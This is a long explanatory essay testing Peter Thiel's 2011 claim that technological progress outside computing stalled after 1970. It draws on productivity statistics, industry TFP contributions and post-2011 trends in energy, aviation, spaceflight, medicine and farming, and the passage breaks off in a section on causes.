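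Labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, but still more slowly than before 1970. TFP growth, at 1.0 per cent a year, is about half its earlier rate. Output per hour rose by 3.0 per cent in 2024 and 2.2 per cent in 2025, and it was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Part of the improvement in output per hour came from revisions, as the bureau raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year after it cut its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. These totals don't measure how much AI has contributed, if anything.

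A deeper objection to all of these comparisons is that they use percentages. The Congressional Research Service mentions a view that innovation adds a roughly constant amount to productivity each year, so the growth *rate* falls as the economy gets richer. Gordon's figures for output per hour fit this view surprisingly well. If an hour's work produced $100 of output in 1970, his rates imply that it produced about $25 in 1920 and $203 in 2014, after inflation, which is a gain of about $1.50 a year before 1970 and $2.30 a year after. But his TFP figures fit it badly. He puts TFP growth after 1970 at barely a third of the earlier rate, so even the absolute yearly gains shrank by nearly half.

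Growth is usually measured in percentages, partly because an extra $2 an hour matters less to someone who already produces $200 an hour than to someone who produces $25. Thiel also uses percentages for incomes and grain yields. But a reader who measures progress in absolute amounts could accept every labour productivity figure in the table and still deny that progress had slowed. That argument wouldn't work for air travel, where the top speed stopped rising in both absolute and percentage terms.

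### Computing's share of the growth

Testing whether computing was the exception requires TFP figures for each industry. An industry's contribution to TFP growth is its weight in the economy multiplied by its own TFP growth, so a small industry can account for most of the total if its TFP grows fast enough. Suppose computing makes up 5 per cent of an economy and its TFP grows by 8 per cent a year, while TFP in the other 95 per cent grows by 0.3 per cent. Computing would add 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 percentage points a year and everything else 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29 points. One-twentieth of the economy would then supply about 58 per cent of its TFP growth.

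Statisticians weight an industry by its sales relative to the whole economy's output, so the weights add up to more than 100 per cent. They use sales because industries sell to each other, and a better chip helps the firms that build it into computers as well as the firm that makes it.

The American economy of the early 1990s was more lopsided than the one in the invented example. The next table uses the contributions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated in 2018 for makers of computers and electronic products. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

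| Period | TFP growth, % a year | Points from computer and electronics makers | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–90 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1990–95 | 0.44 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 1995–2000 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 2000–07 | 1.37 | 0.28 | 1.09 |
| 2007–16 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

From 1990 to 1995, computer and electronics makers accounted for more than all of the country's TFP growth, so the claim that computing was the exception would have been almost exactly right in 1995. By 2011, when Thiel's essay appeared, these manufacturers were contributing very little, and most of the previous decade's TFP growth had come from elsewhere in the economy.

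Productivity growth among computer and electronics makers also slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing* shows their output per worker rising from an index of 8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, or nearly 9 per cent a year. The Bureau's *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, which measures output per hour, shows a rise from 100 to only about 112 between 2017 and 2024, or 1.6 per cent a year. That is slower than the average for American business over much the same period.

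The figures do not show that computers stopped improving. Much of the manufacturing moved to Asia, and when a Taiwanese factory learns to make a better chip, the gain does not count as American productivity. The figures also leave out software and internet firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) gives a broader measure for a later period. It groups computer makers with telecommunications, data processing and computer services. This sector contributed 0.23 of the 0.56 percentage points of yearly TFP growth from 2007 to 2019, and 0.27 of about 0.9 points from 2019 to 2024. The bureau puts software publishers in a different group, with film, music and other publishing. Adding that group brings computing's share to a little under half of the total in both periods, which is an upper limit because the group includes industries other than software.

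Producing information technology accounted for between 30% and 50% of recent TFP growth. That is a large share for one part of the economy, but at least half of the growth came from the rest.

Computing contributes to growth through its use as well as its production. When an accountancy firm buys better software, growth accounting attributes most of the benefit to extra capital rather than to the firm's TFP. Based on figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics release, software and information-processing equipment supplied about 1.3 of the 2.6 percentage points of annual growth in business capital from 2019 to 2024. Since capital has a weight of about three-eighths, they added roughly half a point a year to output growth. This overstates computing's contribution because the category includes photocopiers and medical instruments, but TFP alone clearly understates it.

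#### Which other industries advanced?

The same 2025 release strongly supports Thiel's division between bits and atoms. Its goods-producing sector, which covers farming, mining, utilities, construction and all manufacturing except computers, contributed −0.01 points a year to TFP growth from 2007 to 2019 and 0.00 from 2019 to 2024. In the 2018 figures, manufacturing outside computers subtracted 0.07 points a year from 1987 to 2016, despite one good spell from 2000 to 2007.

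The growth outside computing came mostly from services. Retail added 0.13 points a year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.16 from 2019 to 2024. Between the same periods, the contribution from professional and technical services (such as law, engineering and consulting, but excluding computer services) rose from 0.05 to 0.20, and that from real estate rose from 0.06 to 0.20. It is unclear how much of this growth came from technology. Shops adopted barcodes, warehouse software and online ordering, but those are arguably advances in computing, and it is harder to identify a technology that explains the productivity gain in real estate.

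Averages over large sectors can also hide fast-moving industries. The Congressional Research Service ranked industries by TFP growth from 2010 to 2023, and computer and electronics makers came ninth, at 1.2 per cent a year. Support services for mining came first, at 5.6 per cent, followed by oil and gas extraction at 4.4 per cent. Air transport and publishing, which includes software, tied for third at 2.7 per cent.

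Two of the fields Thiel called stalled, energy and air travel, therefore beat computer manufacturing on the economists' own measure. Oil and gas is a real counterexample, since drillers learned to get much more out of the ground with the same labour and equipment. Air transport is a weaker one, because an airline can raise its TFP by filling more seats without making flights any faster.

Farming is an especially clear example of the difference between speed and contribution. Its TFP grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, almost the same as the information industry's 1.8 per cent, but it added only 0.04 points to national growth because farming is such a small part of the American economy.

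None of these industry figures goes back before 1970, so they can't directly show that each field slowed, but they allow an indirect comparison. Computing was tiny or nonexistent for most of the period from 1920 to 1970, so other industries must have produced nearly all of that period's 1.9 per cent TFP growth. Industries outside the bureau's information and communication sector contributed 1.1 points a year from 2000 to 2007, about 0.3 from 2007 to 2019 and about 0.6 from 2019 to 2024, all well below the earlier rate. This seems to me the strongest statistical evidence for Thiel's claim about the rest of the economy.

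The Roots of Progress objects that if you exclude all the progress, what remains is bound to look stagnant. Electric power stopped being a fast-growing field once the country had electricity, and inventors moved on to other fields. A fair comparison would also exclude the fastest-growing industries from the years before 1970. But this objection can't explain why total TFP growth, which includes computing, also fell by half or more.

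The essay's author came to accept the thesis anyway, mostly by counting technological revolutions. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, several major areas of technology changed completely at about the same time, including manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. Since 1970 only computing and communications have done so, which the author counts as a drop from five simultaneous revolutions to one. The count depends heavily on how one groups technologies, since computing counts as one area however much changes within it. Still, it shows how many fields were advancing at once, which the averages miss.

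### Free services and better products

A different reply to Thiel is that the slowdown is an illusion. GDP counts what people spend, and a lot of what computing provides is free. If families replace paid long-distance calls with free video calls, measured output can fall even though they are better off. Statisticians may also undercount improvements in quality. When a phone costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, they have to decide how much of the improvement to count as extra output.

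Gordon's answer, according to The Roots of Progress, is that GDP has never captured consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A course of penicillin in 1950 was worth far more to a dying patient than it cost. The missing value can explain away a slowdown only if it has grown faster than it used to.

The objection also can't explain why productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, long before free internet services such as Google, which was founded in 1998. Those services might help explain the second slowdown, in the 2000s.

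Free services and unnoticed improvements also look too small to explain the second slowdown. If output per hour had kept growing after 2007 at the 2.7 per cent a year of the previous seven years, it would have been about 15 per cent higher by 2019 than it was. Unmeasured gains would have to make up that whole difference, on top of whatever the statistics were already missing in 2007. In a similar calculation for the slowdown after 2004, the economist Chad Syverson estimated in 2017 that the missing output was around $3 trillion a year, far more than existing estimates of the value of internet services.

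David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by a different method. They found that official figures understated improvements in computer hardware, but that the errors had a larger effect before 2004, when the United States made more of the hardware itself. Correcting them made the measured slowdown in labour productivity after 2004 slightly larger.

One version of the objection remains open. Over the decades, spending has shifted from manufactured goods to services, and it is harder to tell whether a hospital or a school has improved than whether a steel mill has. If statisticians miss more of the progress in services, the shift alone could make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. The Roots of Progress essay mentions this idea but adds that its author had never seen anyone develop it fully. Counting free digital services properly, by contrast,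 would mostly add to measured progress in computing. The overall slowdown would shrink a little, but computing's lead over other technologies would grow.

### From pay back to technology

Thiel relied heavily on wages to argue for a slowdown. That argument may seem unnecessary if TFP supports the slowdown, and it can easily give the wrong answer. TFP grew more than twice as fast from 1995 to 2007 as in the early 1990s, and someone who judged technology only by "stagnation since 1973" would have missed that acceleration.

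Part of the difficulty is that Thiel has used several measures of pay. The essay cites median income. In a talk reported in Pixelstech's *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has stalled*, he said that median wages had risen by 10 per cent since 1973. He told Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution that the average man's hourly pay was "basically flat". Hourly pay has one advantage over household income, which can rise simply because a second person takes a job. Thiel thought many women were working because their husbands' pay had stalled. But a figure for men alone leaves out those women's pay, so it is a poor guide to what technology did for workers in general.

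The choice of price index matters even more. A rise of 10 per cent between 1973 and 2011 is about a quarter of a per cent a year. If the index overstates inflation by a quarter of a point a year, the true gain is about twice as large, and if it understates inflation by the same amount, there is no gain. Thiel suspected that inflation was understated. In 1996, however, a commission set up by the US Senate and led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the official consumer price index was overstating inflation by about 1.1 points a year. The government later changed some of its methods, so that estimate can't be applied to the whole period.

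Pay and productivity can also diverge because statisticians use different prices to adjust them for inflation. They adjust pay for the prices of what workers buy, such as rent and medical care, and productivity for the prices of what businesses produce, including much machinery and software. If rents rise faster than the price of machinery, real pay will lag behind productivity even if workers' share of the proceeds stays the same.

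Thiel put the growth of health insurance and other benefits at 0.2 per cent a year. Over 38 years this comes to about 8 per cent, which would nearly double the 10 per cent rise if the typical worker received it. But some of it probably went on medical costs that rose without any improvement in treatment, and people with good jobs received a disproportionate share.

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, makes a broader objection on his website, steve.blog. He recalls Thiel telling him that fifty years of stagnant American wages meant Moore's law had been an illusion. Jurvetson disagreed and saw "an easier answer in globalization and accelerating income inequality". He is right that wages can't settle whether Moore's law was real, since engineers can count the transistors on a chip. But his alternative explains only the stagnant wages, not the slowdown in TFP. TFP is calculated from total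 output, regardless of who receives the income, so a larger share for the rich doesn't by itself make it grow more slowly.

Thiel could reply that inequality is another result of the slowdown. According to Fortune, he blames disappointing technology for both flat wages and the widening distribution of wealth. Perhaps people fight harder over shares when the total grows slowly. But inequality can widen in fast-growing economies too, so Thiel would need to show how slow technological progress pushed money towards the top.

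Pay can grow much more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and real hourly pay, including benefits, by 1.0 per cent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Using pay to estimate productivity growth that year would have given about half the true figure. If the same gap lasted a decade, productivity would rise by 23 per cent and pay by 10 per cent.

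Technology can even cause wages to stall, as a reader named Severn argued in the comments on Pollack's 2011 post about the essay. Severn thought the most dramatic technological change of the previous thirty years was cheap, fast shipping, which brought foreign competitors much closer and was "wiping out the American middle class". That surely overstates the effect, but the mechanism is sound. Better ships and ports let American firms buy from lower-paid workers abroad, and some American workers lose bargaining power. Pollack agreed that progress could do local damage. Drawing on his own experience, he wrote that cheap audio workstations had helped destroy the recording-studio business and that their sales had not begun to make up for the loss.

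## What has happened since 2011 in the fields the essay called stalled?

Some of the fields Thiel called stalled have advanced since 2011, while others have barely changed. Solar power, batteries and rocket launches have become far cheaper, and American oil output has more than doubled. His essay did not lead readers to expect any of this. Drug companies have released some of the best-selling medicines in history, yet American men live hardly any longer than they did in 2011. Airliners still fly at the speeds of the early 1960s, and grain yields are growing at roughly the slow pace he complained about.

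The stagnation thesis is about the speed of progress, so these advances don't all count equally against it. Some are new abilities, such as landing the booster of an orbital rocket, which SpaceX first did in 2015. New abilities count against Thiel if they arrive about as often, and matter about as much, as they did before 1970. Other advances make an existing ability cheaper, which counts against him if its price falls as fast as comparable prices did before 1970. Others spread an existing technology to more people. This can do more good than invention, but it is weak evidence about speed because the technology may have been developed decades ago.

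Critics often answer Thiel with examples of existing technology being used more widely. He and the chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote in the *Financial Times* that our ability to travel and to extend our lives was "barely increasing". The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2013) replied that passenger miles flown in the United States had grown eighteenfold since 1960 and that jets had never been safer. The safety record is the better reply, since airlines can carry more passengers by buying more of the same aircraft. Tunguz's growth figure also includes the 1960s, when even Thiel thinks progress was fast.

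A revival after 2011 would suggest that the slowdown was ending and that computers no longer deserved to be the great hope "by default". It would not show that Thiel was wrong about the previous forty years.

| Measure | Around 2011 | Latest | Pace since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from new large solar plants, per kilowatt-hour | 42 cents (2010) | 4 cents (2024) | Very fast |
| Battery packs, per kilowatt-hour | About $1,460 (2010) | $117 (2026) | Very fast, with a rise in 2026 |
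| US crude oil output, barrels a day | 5.7 million | 13.6 million (2025) | Long decline reversed |
| Operating US nuclear reactors | 104 | 94 (2025) | Shrinking |
| Cruising speed of airliners | 550–600 mph | 550–600 mph (2026) | None |
| Launching a kilogram into orbit | $19,000 | $3,000–4,000 (2024) | Fast, after decades at a standstill |
| New drugs approved in the US each year | 30 | 46 (2025) | Faster |
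| US cancer deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age | 169 | 142 (2023) | Slightly faster fall |
| Life expectancy of American men | 76.3 years | 76.5 years (2024) | Almost none |
| World grain yield per hectare | 3.7 tonnes | 4.2 tonnes (2023) | Slow |

### Energy

Thiel's essay warned that, without dramatic breakthroughs, the alternative to expensive oil might be cheap, dirty coal rather than wind, algae or solar power. Early in 2011 he had also complained that most clean-technology companies were building power sources that cost more than the old ones, and said "we need something cheaper," as quoted by the Mike Smith Enterprises Blog (2011).

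Solar power has since passed that test. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about 42 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, a fall of 90 per cent after inflation. Panel prices fell by about 11 per cent a year between 1976 and 2011, from roughly $100 a watt to about $2. They then fell faster, by at least 13 per cent a year, to less than 30 cents a watt in 2024. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from about 0.3 per cent in 2011 to about 7 per cent in 2024.

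*Real Men Burn Stuff*, by the economist Paul Krugman, attributes the fall in renewable energy costs to "learning by doing", in which manufacturers get better at making something by making more of it. No single breakthrough explains the fall. CleanTechnica's *Gates & Thiel Are Wrong On Energy, But Thiel Is More Wrong* (2016) had made a similar argument, saying that the remaining work was to improve the technology gradually and scale up factories, logistics and installation crews. CleanTechnica campaigns for renewable energy, and it was much too quick to declare the problem of cloudy and windless days solved, but it was right about where the gains would come from. Thiel was waiting for a new invention and underestimated how much factories could achieve with an existing one.

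Batteries followed a similar path. According to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), packs still cost 92 per cent less in real terms than in 2010, even after rising from $111 to $117 this year. That is an average fall of nearly 15 per cent a year for sixteen years. The 2026 increase was only the second since the series began, and Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes it to soaring demand for storage and to trade disruption. Lu (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, adds that the research firm BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Lu also reports that a pack costs $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America, partly because of tariffs.

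Storage is spreading quickly too. Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* that BloombergNEF expects installations to grow by 45 per cent in 2026. That growth isn't by itself evidence about the pace of invention, but it matters here because storage makes solar power available after dark.

The bigger surprise in the United States was oil and gas. Drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack shale and release the oil and gas trapped inside. Neither technique was new, but together they opened up deposits that nobody had been able to exploit profitably. American crude output had peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and fallen to 5 million by 2008. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, puts it at about 13.6 million in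 2025. The country is now the world's biggest producer of both oil and gas, as the energy writer David Roberts told Krugman in *Talking with David Roberts*.

Thiel partly foresaw this, describing natural gas as abundant and "yet to be tapped" in an interview quoted by the Mike Smith Enterprises Blog. But in his October essay he left gas out of his list of alternatives to oil, and in the 2012 debate with Eric Schmidt, which Ngo and Nixon excerpt, he said there had been "basically no progress on energy". American oil production was already climbing steeply by then. In the essay he also mocked President Obama for aiming for only one-third of oil independence by 2020. That year the United States exported more petroleum than it imported, counting crude and refined products together.

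Thiel's forecast about coal was wrong for the United States and half right for the world. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about 42 per cent in 2011 to about 15 per cent in 2024, mostly because gas was cheaper, so Warren Buffett's railway has had far less coal to carry than Thiel expected. Worldwide, people burned about 8.8 billion tonnes of coal in 2024, a record at the time and some 15 per cent more than in 2011. China accounts for over half of that, though it also builds more solar plants than any other country.

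Thiel's stagnation thesis is more accurate for nuclear power, though he overstates it. He told The Harvard Salient that American regulators had approved "basically no" reactor designs for almost fifty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified several, including General Electric's advanced boiling-water reactor in 1997, Westinghouse's AP1000 in 2006 and NuScale's small modular reactor in 2023. Very few of the approved designs became power stations. Two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of roughly $14 billion. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project the same year its design was certified. China has gone from about 15 operating reactors to nearly 60 since 2011, but nuclear electricity has become no cheaper in the West, and the world generated hardly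 more of it in 2024 than in 2006.

The fall in the price of solar panels and batteries refutes Thiel's claim that progress has slowed, but only for those two technologies. Few goods of any kind before 1970 got cheaper by 15 per cent a year for as long as these have. But the price households pay for electricity supports Thiel. American homes paid an average of 11.7 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2011 and 16.5 cents in 2024, a rise almost exactly in line with inflation, whereas the real price fell for decades before 1970. The cost of wires, storage and back-up power has so far offset most of the savings from solar panels on American household bills.

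### Travel

The top speed of passenger aircraft has not increased since Concorde retired. *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), a Federal Aviation Administration press release, puts the usual speed of airliners at 550 to 600 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about the same speed.

There has been more activity in supersonic flight in the past two years than in the previous twenty. The start-up Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. The FAA gave another company, Hermeus, permission to exceed the speed of sound in test flights (FAA, *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1*, 2026). NASA is testing an aircraft whose shape softens the sonic boom into a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, 2026).

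The rules are changing as well. Since 1973 the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposed replacement, explains that the agency banned the speed because researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept. The new rule would let operators fly at any speed as long as the boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 1.9, according to NASA's measurements. The FAA intends to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027. Congress is also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

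A pilot can meet the limit by a method called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where aircraft cruise, and this difference bends a descending shock wave back upwards. At speeds up to about Mach 1.3, the wave can turn back before it reaches the ground. At Mach 1.2, an aircraft would cover the 2,475 miles from New York to Los Angeles in a little over three hours, ignoring wind and time spent climbing, compared with about four hours and twenty minutes today. Even if airlines buy these aircraft, their speed over land will be below the Mach 2 that Concorde flew at in 1976.

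Driverless taxis are a stronger counterexample, because nobody could build one before 1970 or for a long time afterwards. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities where Waymo, Google's sister company, now offers driverless rides. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has about 3,600 vehicles in its ten largest markets, a third of them in San Francisco. Herger (2026) reproduces these estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, on a blog about self-driving cars. Tunguz wrote in 2013 that Google believed it was five years from turning its prototypes into a product. It took more than seven years for Waymo to open a fully driverless service to the general public, which it did in Phoenix in late 2020.

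Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 57 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The company has an interest in a favourable result, but a generous choice of method alone can't explain so large a gap. Driverless taxis don't get anybody across town sooner, and most of what is new about them is software, so a defender of Thiel could reasonably count them as progress in computing, which he exempted from his thesis.

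### Space

Thiel had good reason to despair about space in 2011. In a remark Wang collected, he said that the Space Shuttle had cost more, done less and been more dangerous than the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, and that the Shuttle's retirement that summer "felt like a close of a frontier". Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that launch costs averaged about $18,500 a kilogram from 1970 to 2000, close to the price Founders Fund had complained about.

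SpaceX brought launch prices down by recovering its boosters, the largest and most expensive part of a rocket. It first landed one in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017. In 2024 it advertised a Falcon 9 launch at about $70 million. At full capacity, that is between $3,000 and $4,000 a kilogram, depending on whether SpaceX recovers the booster. There were 84 attempts worldwide to reach orbit in 2011 and more than 300 in 2025, about half of those in 2025 by SpaceX.

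SpaceX has raised the price of a Falcon 9 launch since 2018, when it was $62 million, so customers have not yet received much of whatever the company saves by reusing boosters. Much of the improvement since 1970 also just reversed the increase in cost that came with the Shuttle. The Falcon 9 is far cheaper per kilogram than the Shuttle, but only somewhat cheaper than the best rocket of 1969, the Saturn V, which by common estimates carried cargo for around $5,000 a kilogram.

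The years before 1970 also set a very high standard. The first Sputnik, launched in 1957, weighed 84 kilograms. Ten years later the Saturn V could put well over 100 tonnes into orbit, an increase no later decade has come close to matching. In 1969 it carried men to the moon, where nobody has walked since 1972. Even so, space has had the clearest revival of any field in the essay. Landing and reusing boosters is a new physical capability, and it made possible the thousands of satellites that now supply internet access to ships, farms and armies.

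Thiel might not disagree, since his firm helped pay for it. In the 2014 interview with Ezra Klein that Ngo and Nixon excerpt, he said that Tesla and SpaceX "are not IT companies", and that people valued them so highly because they were so rare. That was a fair description in 2014. He was also conceding that determined engineers could make fast progress outside computing, which is harder to reconcile with talk of a single great hope.

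### Medicine

The essay's clearest forecast about medicine, "far fewer blockbuster drugs in the pipeline", failed badly. A blockbuster is a drug with sales of more than $1 billion a year. In 2024, sales of the cancer drug Keytruda, which the FDA first approved in 2014, were $29.5 billion, and sales of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, were nearly as high.

The number of new drugs has also grown. The FDA's drug centre approved 30 in 2011, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Thiel said in a talk that Wang quotes that approvals had dropped to a third of their level twenty years earlier. That is true only if the best year of the 1990s (53 approvals in 1996) is compared with the worst of the following decade (18 in 2007). But a cure and a slightly better eye drop each count as one approval, and about half of the drugs approved in 2024 were for rare diseases. Thiel suggested to The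 Harvard Salient that the FDA approves expensive drugs for a few hundred patients but would be tough on a broad blockbuster that might bankrupt the country.

Semaglutide does not fit that theory well. It belongs to a family of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In the main obesity trial, which reported in 2021, patients on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4 per cent on a placebo. A later trial found 20 per cent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among overweight patients with heart disease. The FDA took about six months to approve it for weight loss. By 2024, one in eight American adults said in a KFF poll that they had taken a drug of this kind. No earlier medicine had treated obesity so well, and some had damaged patients' hearts, so semaglutide gave doctors a new ability.

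The mRNA vaccines are another advance. They deliver genetic instructions that a patient's own cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Covid vaccine developers beat it with the help of pandemic funding and urgency, and some thirty years of earlier mRNA research. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that Covid vaccines of all types prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year.

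Gene editing has moved more slowly from laboratory to clinic. In 2012, scientists showed that they could use the bacterial system CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. The FDA approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle-cell disease, in December 2023. In the trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without the severe pain the disease causes. The treatment costs $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy, so few people have had it. But Thiel's claim is about how fast technology advances, so the small number of patients matters less than the fact that the treatment exists.

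Cancer has not been defeated, as Congress once hoped, but the trend in death rates does not fit the stagnation thesis. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer rose from 194 per 100,000 people in 1950 to 199 in 1970 and about 215 in 1991, then fell to 169 in 2011 and 142 in 2023. It fell by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1991 and 2011 and 1.5 per cent a year after that. By this measure, progress began in the 1990s. However, a good part of the decline came from people giving up smoking, which is not a technological advance, and the earlier rise came largely from people taking it up.

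By contrast, life expectancy for American men has barely risen, from 76.3 years in 2011 to 76.5 in 2024. The essay had noted that gains were already shrinking. Covid temporarily lowered the figure by about three years, but it does not explain the lack of growth before 2020. Drug overdoses killed about twice as many Americans in 2024 as in 2011, and deaths from heart disease no longer fell as they once had. Thiel's forecast was correct here, and even too optimistic. However, life expectancy has become a nearly useless measure of medical technology in the United States, because a fentanyl epidemic can offset the benefits of excellent new drugs.

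Alzheimer's disease was the essay's example of a war that nobody would dare to start. In 2025 Thiel told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that there had been zero progress on dementia in forty to fifty years. He blamed researchers' fixation on beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2023 the FDA had fully approved lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid. Over 18 months, patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale and patients on lecanemab by 1.21, a slowing of 27 per cent. About one in eight patients on lecanemab had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. The FDA approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024.

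"Zero" is therefore wrong, but not by much. Many neurologists doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and neither drug restores lost memories. More encouragingly, the rate of new dementia cases at a given age has fallen, with little help from drugs. A 2020 study of nearly 50,000 people in Europe and the United States found a decline of about 13 per cent a decade since 1988, probably because people had healthier hearts and more schooling.

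### Farming

The essay described the Green Revolution as fading, and grain yields are still growing more slowly than they did before 1990. The world's average cereal yield rose from about 3.7 tonnes a hectare in 2011 to 4.2 in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is growth of 1.1 per cent a year, half the rate Lester Brown reported for 1950 to 1990 and a little below the rate he reported for the next two decades.

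American farmers harvested about 29 bushels of maize an acre in 1940, 86 in 1969 and 187 in 2025, according to the Department of Agriculture. Annual growth fell from 3.8 per cent between 1940 and 1969 to 1.4 per cent since then, but the number of bushels added each year barely changed, from about 2.0 to 1.8. Maize therefore fits the view that innovation adds a roughly constant amount each year, although maintaining that pace has taken much more research than it used to.

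The essay even warned that "technological famine may lead to real old-fashioned famine". That has not happened, and world cereal production grew by roughly a fifth between 2011 and 2024, while population grew by about 15 per cent. Since the essay appeared, UN-backed monitors have declared famines in South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza, all during wars that stopped food from reaching people. Food prices reached a new peak in 2022, but that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, one of the world's largest grain exporters.

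### Are falling prices a reply to Thiel?

Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley think debates about flying cars and fusion leave out most of what has improved. In an essay based on their book *Superabundance*, they measure progress by time prices. A time price is how long a buyer has to work to afford something. To calculate it, they divide the money price by hourly income. If a bag of rice costs $6 and a buyer earns $12 an hour, its time price is half an hour. If the price rises to $8 and her pay rises to $32, the time price falls to fifteen minutes.

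They found that the average time price of 50 basic commodities, including foods, fuels and metals, fell by 71.6 per cent between 1980 and 2018. The same amount of work therefore bought 3.52 times as much in 2018 as in 1980, a gain of about 3.4 per cent a year for each person. After multiplying by population growth, they calculated that the worldwide abundance of resources grew by 4.84 per cent a year. The gains for manufactured goods were similar. An hour's work bought an American blue-collar worker 3.61 times as many everyday items, such as appliances and clothes, in 2019 as in 1979.

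These large gains are good evidence against the view that ordinary people have gained nothing from the past forty years. They also weaken Thiel's argument from commodity prices, since he treated expensive oil and food as signs of technological failure without asking how much faster incomes had grown in much of the world. But starting in 1980 makes the gains look larger, because oil was then near the top of the price spike that Thiel calls the Carter catastrophe. Thiel also had a point when he said that Ehrlich, who lost his bet on prices over the 1980s, would have won it in most later decades, though Thiel measured prices in money rather than hours of work.

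The more serious difficulty is that goods can become more affordable without anybody inventing anything. When a Chinese farmer takes a job in a factory that uses machinery designed in Germany in the 1960s, his income rises and the time price of his dinner falls. By Tupy and Pooley's figures, the working time that bought a Chinese worker one basket of food in 1960 bought 27 baskets in 2021, compared with 5.35 for an Indian worker and 4.45 for an American. China's gain was six times America's because China started much further behind and adopted what others had already worked out, not because its engineers invented six times as much.

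A reader who commented on the essay asked how fast time prices had fallen in the forty or fifty years before the period Tupy and Pooley chose. A fall of 71.6 per cent can't show that progress kept its earlier pace unless there is an earlier figure to compare it with. Another reader objected to comparing America with China, because it is easier to copy a technology than to invent one. The first reader agreed, but suspected that America between 1920 and 1970 would look more like recent China than like recent America, in which case time prices would show the same slowdown as the usual statistics.

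Tupy and Pooley mention 18 sets of data, several of which go back to 1850, and report that resource abundance grew by an average of 4.38 per cent a year across them. They offer this as a response to Thiel's remark that economic growth of 4 per cent would solve every problem in American society. But their figure covers the whole world's resources and rises whenever population does, while Thiel was talking about the output of one rich country. An average over so long a period also can't show whether the pace changed around 1970. It would be a much better test to split the long series at that date and use only the wages of countries that were already rich, and the results could contradict Thiel's thesis.

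## Why would progress outside computing have slowed?

Discovery has become harder in nearly every field that economists have studied, including computing. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. But discovery was getting harder at about the same pace before 1970, so the growing difficulty alone can't explain why progress slowed when it did. Thiel blames culture, fear and regulation. The timing of regulation fits the slowdown well in a few fields, such as supersonic flight. But he gets some of the history wrong and offers little evidence that his causes explain the slowdown in other fields.

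### Thiel's reluctant answer

Thiel worries that discussing the causes of the slowdown divides the left from the right. He also told The Harvard Salient that "why" questions are "over-determined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to slow progress. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he listed overregulation, failing educational institutions, and the possibility that there is less left to find in fields such as particle physics.

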